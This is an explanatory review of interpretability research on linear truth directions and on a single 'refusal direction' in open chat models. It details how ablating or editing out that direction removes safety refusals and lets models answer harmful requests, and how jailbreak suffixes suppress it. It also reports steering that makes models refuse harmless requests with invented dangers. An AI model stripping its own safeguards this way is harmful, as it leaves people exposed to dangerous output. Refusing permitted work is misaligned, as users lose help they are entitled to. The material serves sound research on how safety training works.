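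The last row shows that a direction fitted to non-factual text, which separates only likely from unlikely endings, also shifted the 13B model's verdicts considerably. It was far better than the direction fitted to number comparisons at shifting them from false to true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may reflect the correlation of .95 between truth and likelihood in the translations, but they list the result among the questions they couldn't answer. If their suggestion is right, the translations were a poor choice for this test. Negated translations, where the correlation is −.89, would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the interventions did not include them. The evidence against the likelihood explanation therefore comes mainly from the transfer experiments. The interventions show that the model uses these directions when it judges a statement, but they don't establish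 that it uses them to represent truth.

### Negation and a second direction

Marks and Tegmark showed that negated training data repair a probe but left open whether the model has one general truth direction or separate ones for affirmative and negated statements. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler addressed this in *Truth is Universal*. They modelled the activation of a statement as

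activation ≈ topic mean + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Ordinary least squares gives both directions.

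Suppose that t_G is (1, 0), t_P is (0, 2) and the topic mean is zero. Affirmative statements then lie at (1, 2) if true and (−1, −2) if false, and a probe fitted to them scores along (1, 2). Negated statements lie at (1, −2) if true and (−1, 2) if false, so the true ones score 1 − 4 = −3 and the false ones score 3, and the probe misclassifies both. If t_P were as long as t_G, all negated statements would score zero and the probe would do no better than chance. These two cases explain why some probes fall to chance on negated statements and others do worse than chance. Balanced training data work because the t_P terms cancel when averaged over both kinds of statement, leaving the difference-in-means pointing along t_G.

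In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in five other models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, which removed one limitation of the original work. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or German translations, revealed no further direction of comparable importance. When the training data included negations, the probes fitted with labels did about equally well on new topics. Logistic regression was right 94.6% of the time, Bürger and colleagues' classifier 93.9% and mass-mean probing 92.2%. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, was right 84.8% of the time. Vicidomini found the same reversal in a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated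 ones, while a general direction reached 0.954 on negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, although it didn't generalize to other topics.

Whether truth appears as one direction or two may also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive one faded. On this reading, the two directions are a stage in the formation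 of a single one, much like the rotation Marks and Tegmark saw in their plots of the 13B model.

### Harder statements and other settings

Statements about the location of one city require the model to recall a single fact. Poulis and colleagues extended the same data to counting, with statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany." Probes trained on simple statements did well on negations and on pairs joined by "and" but poorly on counts. A probe trained on counts over two cities, where the model can check both facts, had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so a linear signal was present, but along another direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also lost accuracy on sums with two, and lost more on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length might contribute to these failures, since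 longer lists and sums make longer statements.

The best-fitting directions for simple facts also depended on the prompt. When the model was asked whether a statement was correct, they were almost at right angles to the directions found when the statement was just presented. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examined the effect of model capability by training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on their negations in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Poulis and colleagues summarise its results as showing that truth directions carried over well between simple logical variants of a statement and less well to question-answering benchmarks.

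The strongest evidence against a general direction comes from question answering. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven datasets that ranged from trivia to biology and school mathematics. Probes transferred among the trivia datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity was below 0.5, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are perpendicular. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports no pair above 0.31 for three question-answering benchmarks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

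These studies are evidence against the idea that a probe fitted to facts about cities will recognise correct answers in general. They don't contradict Marks and Tegmark, who had excluded question answering from their claims. Whether a model's answer to a word problem is correct depends on many steps, and a probe may be detecting signs of difficulty or uncertainty specific to that task.

### A spectrum of truth directions

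Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both sides are right. On their account, a model contains some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in several, and some that track it in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of these, so a general direction may still exist even if the probe fails in other domains.

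They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, true within a work of fiction, and ethical (where "true" means the behaviour described is acceptable). Two other datasets involved a form of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

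Probes transferred well among the five types of statement but hardly at all to the two datasets on lying, where AUROC was around 0.55. A probe trained on all of the data did well on every type of statement and on both lying datasets. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general direction exists.

The inference is open to doubt, because a jointly trained probe might only add up several narrow directions. Azizian and colleagues found that summing the weights of their separate probes worked about as well as joint training, and took this as a sign that the directions were independent. Performance on domains left out of training is a better test of whether a direction is shared. By that standard, the five types of statement share a direction in Llama-3.3-70B, while agreeing with a mistaken user has to be learned separately.

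Ying and colleagues also object to the use of ordinary cosine similarity. Activations vary a lot along fewer than 100 directions and barely at all along thousands of others, where a probe's weights make no practical difference. Their alternative weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb))

where a and b are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Suppose that the data have a variance of 100 in one dimension and 0.01 in the other, with no correlation between them. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which makes them look like near opposites. The weighted similarity is 99.91 / 100.09, or 0.998, because on these data they give almost identical scores.

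This weighted similarity almost perfectly predicted how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. Part of that success follows from how the measure is defined, because it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. Still, the result means that a low ordinary cosine similarity is weak evidence for separate truth directions. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly are stronger evidence.

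To separate the directions that work across domains from those that work in only one, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, each worked across domains. After removing these and other shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. Each probe worked well on its own domain but performed near chance on the others. Some of these narrow directions may reflect quirks of the data, since another language model had written most of the statements.

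On 1,024 factual questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the narrow directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe can read the general direction as a combination of narrow ones, while only the narrow ones influence what the model outputs. The effects are small, and this general direction also had to cover agreement with mistaken users, which may have made it work less well for plain facts. The large effects in LLaMA-2 were on a different task, labelling a statement as TRUE or FALSE.

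### What "linearly represented" can mean

A direction's meaning can shift with the context, even for a fixed model, layer and type of question. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They included prompts that asked for reversed answers in the training data, so that the direction would not just follow whatever answer the prompt called for. Then they replayed a conversation in which an AI system comes to claim that it is conscious. Basic science questions kept their place along the direction, but for questions about the model's own consciousness, the answer that started on the factual side ended on the non-factual side. The same happened when the conversation was a script written by another model.

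How well a direction separates true from false statements also depends on the model's knowledge. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Vicidomini studied most closely, a single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on common facts that the model could reproduce and 0.792 on a broader set of facts, of which the model could complete only about a third correctly.

There is therefore good evidence that models represent truth linearly for short, uncontroversial factual statements that they are likely to know and that appear without misleading context. In open models from several families, with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the middle layers separates true from false statements of this kind across topics. With suitable training data, the direction also works on negated statements. Counting, multi-step arithmetic, the correctness of a model's own answers, and agreement with a mistaken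 user each seem to need separate directions. The direction for simple facts could still be tracking common belief rather than truth.

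## From a search for a refusal circuit to a refusal direction

Research on refusal started with a behaviour that is visible in a model's replies, and so is easier to detect than whether the model treats a statement as true. The group that eventually explained refusal with a single direction was originally looking for the parts of the network that produce refusals.

### A refusal vector for red-teaming

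In August 2023, Nina Panickssery, then known as Nina Rimsky, proposed using a "refusal vector" for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers usually look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Panickssery suggested perturbing the model's activations instead. If changing the activations along one direction easily makes a model stop refusing, she argued, some prompt could probably do the same. If no small change has this effect, that might be a stronger guarantee of safety than having tried many prompts without success.

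She tested the idea on Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to decline questions of opinion as well as dangerous requests. She used two other language models to generate questions, each with one answer that refused and one that complied, and computed a vector from the difference in activations. When she subtracted this vector, the model gave its opinion of political parties, predicted that Apple's shares would do well and said it wanted to take over the world. It also said it loved cereal, so its statement about taking over the world is poor evidence of a hidden ambition. It was also unclear how large a subtracted vector a safe model should withstand, since nobody knew how much adversarial prompting a vector of a given size was equivalent to.

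Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed the method further in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They used pairs of prompts with the same question and the same two answers that differed only in the letter chosen at the end. The vector was the average difference between activations at that letter. Because both prompts in a pair contain the same request, its harmfulness cancels out, and the remaining difference should reflect the choice to refuse.

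They tested the vector on 50 new multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 13B Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.86 with it added. They also tried a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation, that told the model to refuse. This raised the unsteered probability to 0.95, and subtracting the vector lowered it only to 0.82.

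### Six attention heads

Panickssery also mentored Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. In *Refusal mechanisms* (December 2023), Arditi and Obeso reported a first attempt to trace refusal through Llama-2-7b-chat. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a …", so that only the object differed. The harmful objects included a bomb and a virus, and the harmless ones included a pie and a teddy bear.

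To measure refusal without generating whole replies, they compared two possible first words:

refusal score = logit("Sorry") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability. If "Sorry" has a logit of 12 and "Sure" has 9, the refusal score is 3, and the model is e³, or about 20, times as likely to begin with "Sorry" as with "Sure".

Arditi and Obeso then patched activations from the harmful runs into the harmless ones, much as Marks and Tegmark had patched activations from a statement about Toronto into one about Chicago. Patching the object itself had a large effect, as expected. Patching the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn had a less obvious effect, at layers 5 to 15. Like the full stop in Marks and Tegmark's statements, this token is the same in every prompt, so the signal must come from earlier tokens. When they patched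 only this token's activation at layer 9, the model refused to explain how to make a pie. The refusal still mentioned the pie, so the patch had left the model's representation of the task intact.

Each layer's attention has several heads that work in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens. Most of the signal came from heads in layers 5 to 10, and six of them stood out. Patching only these six produced a cheerful reply about pies, with a warning against illegal ingredients. When the researchers also doubled the heads' contributions, the model refused outright. It declined to explain how to make a fishing rod, saying that someone might fish without a licence. It also declined to explain how to make a teddy bear, saying that creating a living being is a delicate process.

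In the reverse experiment, Arditi and Obeso tried to suppress refusal on harmful requests. They gave the six heads the outputs those heads would have had on harmless requests, and in a separate test they ablated the heads altogether. The model still refused strongly both times. The heads were therefore sufficient to induce refusal but not necessary for it, so the model must have had other ways to produce refusal.

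The same post describes a first refusal direction. For each of the six heads, the researchers subtracted the head's mean output on harmless prompts from its mean output on harmful ones. The six differences were similar, so the researchers averaged them into a single direction. Adding this direction to the residual stream made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie. Subtracting it made the model comply with a harmful request, even though disabling the six heads had no effect. This is probably because disabling the heads removes only what they contribute, whereas subtracting the direction also counteracts what other components add along it.

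The experiments were small and used one type of request, and the steering results were individual examples, not rates over a test set. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four of the heads appeared every time.

### From components to features

Over the following winter, Arditi and Obeso continued the work in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, where Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised them. They wanted to find the refusal circuit, the set of attention heads and neurons that together turn a harmful request into a refusal. They found the rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the forum post that previewed the group's results that April. In hindsight, they suspected that fine-tuning doesn't create many new mechanisms. Other research suggested that it changes the weights only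 slightly and nudges activations towards particular regions. A behaviour that arises this way might not have a distinctive circuit.

They therefore turned from looking for the components that produce refusal to looking for what those components have in common. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request produce one intermediate feature, which puts the model into a mode in which it refuses. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal, and inserting it should cause refusal. Arditi was the first to find that ablating a single direction prevented refusal, as predicted. The project's supervisor later described this approach as a fallback idea in a comment on the post.

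Arditi and colleagues submitted the full paper in June 2024, revised it until October, and published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year.

### Choosing one direction from many candidates

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from existing safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests to a chat model. They recorded activations at every layer for each post-instruction token. These are the fixed tokens that a chat template places between the user's request and the reply, so the model has already processed the whole request when it reaches them. The difference-in-means between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, computed for each layer and token, gave one candidate for the refusal direction r.

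A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidates. The researchers tested each one on separate validation sets of harmful and harmless instructions. They chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful instructions, provided that adding it increased refusal of harmless ones and that removing it only slightly changed the model's predictions on harmless instructions.

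As in 2023, they estimated refusal from the first token alone. If P is the total probability of tokens that typically open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", then

refusal metric = ln(P / (1 − P))

This is zero when P is 0.5, about 2.9 when P is 0.95, and about −2.9 when P is 0.05.

The researchers left out candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers. Activations there are close to the model's output, so a direction might represent little more than the word "I". Removing that direction would stop the model from writing its usual opening without affecting whatever led to the refusal.

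The selection step is a weak point of the method. In his collected forum posts, *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi called it the most finicky part and the one he was least satisfied with. Working with newer models, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that for many models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, removing most of the candidates had too many side effects. The 2024 paper is meant as proof that a suitable direction exists, and it acknowledges that there are probably better ways to find one.

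### Removing the direction

The main experiment covered 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues found a separate direction for each model and ablated it at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set whose ten categories include fraud, malware, harassment and disinformation.

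They removed the direction everywhere so that they could interpret the result. Arditi explained that a model that can never represent the direction can't use it, so any change in behaviour can be attributed to its absence. Removing it everywhere turned out to be unnecessary in a small Qwen model, where only a narrow band of middle layers mattered. This suggests that the model computes the direction before those layers and reads it within them.

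The researchers scored each reply in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains at least one phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta fine-tuned to detect harmful content, rates the reply as safe. Matching phrases is cheap and works well on stock refusals, but it can't tell whether a reply is coherent or harmful. Some invented replies to a request for a phishing email show how the two scores can differ:

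| Reply | Refusal score | Expected safety score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 1 | 1 |
| A convincing phishing email | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, this is illegal", followed by the email | 1 | 0 |
| Advice on how to recognise phishing | 0 | 1 |
| The same meaningless phrase, over and over | 0 | 1 |

By phrase matching alone, the last two replies would look like successful removals of refusal, and the third like a failure.

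Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. Ablation made refusals rare and harmful replies common. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from about 95% to 1%, and the share rated safe fell from about 97% to 15%. So at least 14 of the 100 replies after ablation were safe but contained no refusal phrase. Some of these may have been evasive or useless, so the drop in refusal phrases somewhat overstates how often the model complied.

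This result went beyond earlier work. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Panickssery and colleagues' vector changed multiple-choice answers but did not effectively bypass refusals in open-ended answers. The post also discusses Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 found directions separating harmful from harmless instructions in the model Vicuna 13B. They used these directions to increase refusal but did not report results on preventing it.

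Editing a model's weights can make the same removal permanent. Arditi and colleagues measured the removal's side effects on models edited this way.

### Adding the direction

For the second test, Arditi and colleagues gave the models 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and added the vector r to the activations of all tokens, but only at the layer it came from. The models normally answered such instructions but now refused most of them. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning because the technology could be used for malicious purposes. It also advised against using gamification in education because it can be addictive.

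The preview had set each activation's projection on the direction to the average projection for harmful prompts, instead of adding r. Arditi reported that the two methods work about equally well, because most harmless prompts have a projection close to zero. Suppose the average projection is 10 for harmful prompts and 0.2 for harmless ones, so that r has a length of 9.8. Adding r moves a harmless prompt from 0.5 to 10.3, while setting the projection directly moves it to 10.

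This also helps explain why ablation works so well on refusal. Ablation sets the projection to zero, a value typical of harmless prompts, so a harmful request then looks like a harmless one along this direction.

### Effects on other abilities

Damaging the whole model might also stop it from refusing, so Arditi and colleagues ran the altered models on four standard benchmarks. Scores on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) barely changed. In the five larger models that the paper tabulates, from Gemma 7B to Qwen 72B, no score on these three changed by more than about 1.5 points, and some rose.

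TruthfulQA was the exception. Its questions tempt people, and models trained on their writing, to repeat popular misconceptions. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models, and the largest drop across the full set of 13 was 5.9 points. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. Models that no longer refuse may well answer these questions differently. An earlier study that removed safety training by further fine-tuning had found a similar drop.

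If this explanation were complete, any intervention that suppressed refusal equally well should lower the score by about the same amount. Wollschläger and colleagues provide a partial test. They found directions by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector step by step to meet a stated goal, and their goal included leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Ablating these directions was about as effective against refusal as ablating the difference-in-means, but cost less on TruthfulQA:

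| Model | No intervention | Difference-in-means ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

The optimised directions reduced the loss by 40% on average across seven models. A good part of the loss therefore seems to come from other things that the difference-in-means direction happens to include, rather than from removing refusal itself. The rest is consistent with the original explanation.

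The benchmarks mostly test short answers with a known solution, and they barely measure whether a model can still hold a sensible conversation. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure and that each of their metrics is flawed.

### Llama 2 and its system prompt

The clearest exception to the main result appeared on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, where a classifier judges whether the model has actually carried out the request. Arditi and colleagues tested models with the direction removed, both with and without the default system prompt. The Llama 2 models complied far less often when the prompt was present:

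| Model, direction removed | Complied, with system prompt | Complied, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The Qwen models complied with roughly 75 to 84% of the requests either way. One difference is that Llama 2's default prompt includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful or unethical content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. Removing the direction leaves the ability to follow instructions largely intact, so a Llama 2 model may still follow its prompt and decline a harmful request, even if it no longer has the usual internal signal to refuse.

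Work from earlier in 2024 fits this reading. According to the preview, Zheng and colleagues found that system prompts hardly affect how well activations separate harmful from harmless requests, but shift activations along a different direction that influences refusal more directly. A method that estimates its direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests could easily miss this shift, because the prompt affects both classes alike. Panickssery and colleagues' results with Llama 2 13B also fit this reading, since their vector only partly overcame a system prompt with an instruction to refuse.

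### "Necessary", "sufficient" and "single"

The ablation results are evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal, and they are much stronger than the evidence for the six attention heads. The model kept refusing after Arditi and Obeso disabled the heads, but refusals nearly disappeared in models of very different sizes and origins when the larger group removed the direction. The Llama 2 results show, however, that the direction is necessary only under certain conditions. When the system prompt explicitly told the 70-billion-parameter model to be safe, it failed to comply with more than 95% of harmful requests even with the direction removed. Some of these failures may have been confused answers rather than refusals, but the system prompt's large effect is hard to explain unless the model can also refuse without the direction.

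An ablation that stops refusals may not have removed exactly the direction the model uses, because ablating a nearby direction can have almost the same effect. Suppose a model relies on a feature with unit vector f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the ablated unit vector u. Ablation turns f into f − 0.8u, whose projection on f is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The feature would then have 36% of its original strength, which might be too weak to trigger a refusal.

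Whether adding the direction is enough to cause refusal depends on how much of it is added. Arditi called the paper's intervention "pretty extreme" because it shifted every token by the full difference between harmful and harmless prompts. A model's response to such a large shift might have little to do with its ordinary refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested a more limited version on eight newer models, adding a direction fitted to each model at only two token positions before the reply began. At one and a half times the average shift from which the direction came, refusal of unaltered requests rose by between 4 and 39 percentage points. Half that amount always raised refusal by less. Random directions of equal length, perpendicular to the fitted one, changed refusal by at most 2 points. The effect is therefore specific to the direction, but in some models adding a moderate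 amount makes refusal only slightly more likely.

Of the three words, "single" has the weakest support. The method computes many candidate directions and keeps one, so it always returns one direction, however many would have worked. Its success shows that removing one direction can be enough to suppress refusal across many kinds of harmful request, which was not obvious beforehand. This doesn't rule out other such directions, and Wollschläger and colleagues later found several. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions but presents them only as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming that the direction causally mediates refusal.

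In the preview, the group gave another argument for a single dimension. After a certain layer, the first principal component of the activations (the direction along which they vary most) coincided with the difference-in-means and was enough to separate harmful from harmless instructions. This shows that the activations for the two sets of instructions differ mainly along one direction. It is weaker evidence about refusal, because a model could represent this difference in one dimension and still have more than one way of turning it into a refusal.

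### Refusal, harm or danger

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" only for what it does. They write that it might represent another concept, such as harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation. Their data can't show which is right, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. Any direction that separates the two sets will therefore track both harmfulness and refusal.

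Several observations suggest that the direction is related to harm. When Arditi and Obeso first steered with such a direction in 2023, they thought it was a harmfulness feature that the model computes as a step toward refusal. The refusals that the group later induced also tended to invent dangers, as with the books about machine learning. It was as if the model had first classified the request as harmful and then generated a reason. The direction also seems to exist before refusal training. In base models, which had not yet learned to refuse, harmful and harmless instructions already differed along directions taken from the corresponding chat models. Arditi had reached a similar view in preliminary work, that base models learn a feature for harm and safety training connects refusal to it.

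Jailbreaks, however, suggest that the refusal direction follows the model's behaviour more closely than a pure measure of harm would. Arditi and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes suppress this direction. According to the preview, Zou and colleagues' harmfulness directions still classified requests correctly after such a suffix had been appended, although the model refused less often. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) summarises later work by Zhao and colleagues, which locates harmfulness mainly at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the template tokens that follow. The 2024 method took its candidate directions from the template tokens, where, on this account, the refusal signal is stronger than the harmfulness signal.

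## Whether refusal has one direction or several

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal can mean that changing activations along one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses. It can also mean that the model represents refusal in only one dimension, so no independent direction would have the same effect. Or it can mean that the direction represents refusal itself rather than something that usually leads to it, such as harm. Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 models that one direction is enough to change behaviour, but they left open what that direction represents. Later studies have mostly tested whether refusal is one-dimensional.

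A direction can cause refusals even when it represents something else, such as harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues report in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that adding a harmfulness direction could make models refuse harmless requests, although the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues started their gradient-based search from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and ablating it made the model answer harmful ones. They ran the search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

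They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. Take N perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N. The cone contains every vector of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

except the zero vector. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8), which would need a negative multiple of b₂. The definition excludes negative multiples because subtracting b₂ would weaken refusal while adding b₁ strengthened it. In a refusal cone, every direction has to control refusal, not just the N vectors that define it.

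To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and measured how well ablating each one suppressed refusal. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions. This decline came at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their activations have fewer entries (1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter one). In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped sharply beyond four dimensions.

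A cone does not by itself prove that the model uses several dimensions. Suppose refusal depends only on an activation's projection on f = (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between b₁ and b₂. Adding any vector in the cone then increases that projection and makes refusal more likely. The ablation results are harder to explain with one direction. Removing b₁ from f leaves (0, 0.71), whose projection on f is half the original. In five dimensions, with f equally close to all five vectors, removing one would leave 80%. A single direction could therefore explain the ablation results only if losing a small part of the signal were enough to prevent a refusal.

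Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, but ablating either one weakened the other in later layers, because those layers compute their output from activations that the ablation has already changed. They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one does not change the other direction's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer.

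Even with this criterion built into the search, they found several refusal directions independent of the difference-in-means and of one another. Each suppressed refusal much better than a random vector, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several at once worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar improvement, which suggests that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal process.

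These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal has only one dimension. They are weaker evidence about what the model does in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for vectors that have a certain effect, and a model may never use such a vector on its own. They did find that text appended to a request could suppress one of the independent directions, so inputs can at least affect it. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed fully distinct mechanisms because every search used the same target replies, which the model had produced while the researchers ablated or added the difference-in-means direction.

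Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues had questioned linearity a month earlier, in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (2025). They plotted the activations of six models, each with at most 3.2 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless instructions. Non-linear plotting methods separated the two groups more cleanly than principal components did. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 very strong separation, the best non-linear score for Qwen2 1.5B was −0.89, compared with −0.44 for principal components. These results are weak evidence about refusal, because the non-linear methods are designed to bring out clusters and the researchers did not test whether intervening on the activations changed the models' behaviour.

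### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern requests that exceed the model's abilities or treat it as human, and two concern requests too incomplete or vague to answer. The last is over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

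The researchers computed one difference-in-means direction for each kind of non-compliance, using 32 prompts that called for it and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for missing abilities or missing information.

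Directions this far apart can still have a lot in common. Let a and b be unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6. Ablating a turns b into

b − 0.6a

which has length √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. So 80% of b's length survives, and the two directions are clearly distinct. But adding 10a to an activation also moves it by 6 along b, and the direction halfway between a and b has a cosine of about 0.89 with each of them. If this shared component does most of the work of triggering a refusal, steering along either direction will have much the same effect.

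The steering results fit this explanation. The researchers used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Steering increased refusals without making the model better at choosing what to refuse. The direction for incomplete requests was weaker in the other two models, and in Qwen it had almost no effect. The similarity in Gemma is also less striking because the model refused nearly everything, which left little room for the directions to differ, though the non-safety directions approached near-total refusal somewhat more gradually.

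The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. The direction for humanising requests made the model stress that it was not a person, and the one for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* measures a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B, using questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says. The model normally declined these by describing itself as an AI. When the researchers added the direction from ordinary to harmful prompts, it still declined, but its use of words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was at most 2.16. The reverse intervention, on harmful requests, had a much smaller effect. These rates come from only ten prompts, and the researchers estimated each direction from ten prompts per category.

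*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks for what different kinds of refusal have in common using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set. In Gemma and Llama, the 11 kinds of refusal shared a small group of features, and each kind also had its own, such as features for legal disclaimers. Steering with the ten features most associated with one kind of refusal again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

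The paper's ablation results are harder to interpret. According to the text, removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals but left about 30 to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. But removing the same direction reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals, depending on the model, on a pool of harmful prompts from all categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 70 to 87%. The mixed direction's success makes sense if the categories' directions share a component. If 11 unit vectors all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each, so it would be closer to each vector than any of the others is. The low figures for the safety direction are hard to reconcile with the paper's own description, and with the 2024 experiments, in which refusals nearly disappeared.

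### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model should also refuse when it does not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared this kind of refusal with safety refusals on 213 sets of four matched prompts. One prompt in a set might ask for a nonexistent person's phone number, and another for the number of a real person whose privacy the model should protect. The other two are controls, which replace these targets with ones the model can properly help with. Subtracting the activations on the controls removes most of the influence of topic and wording.

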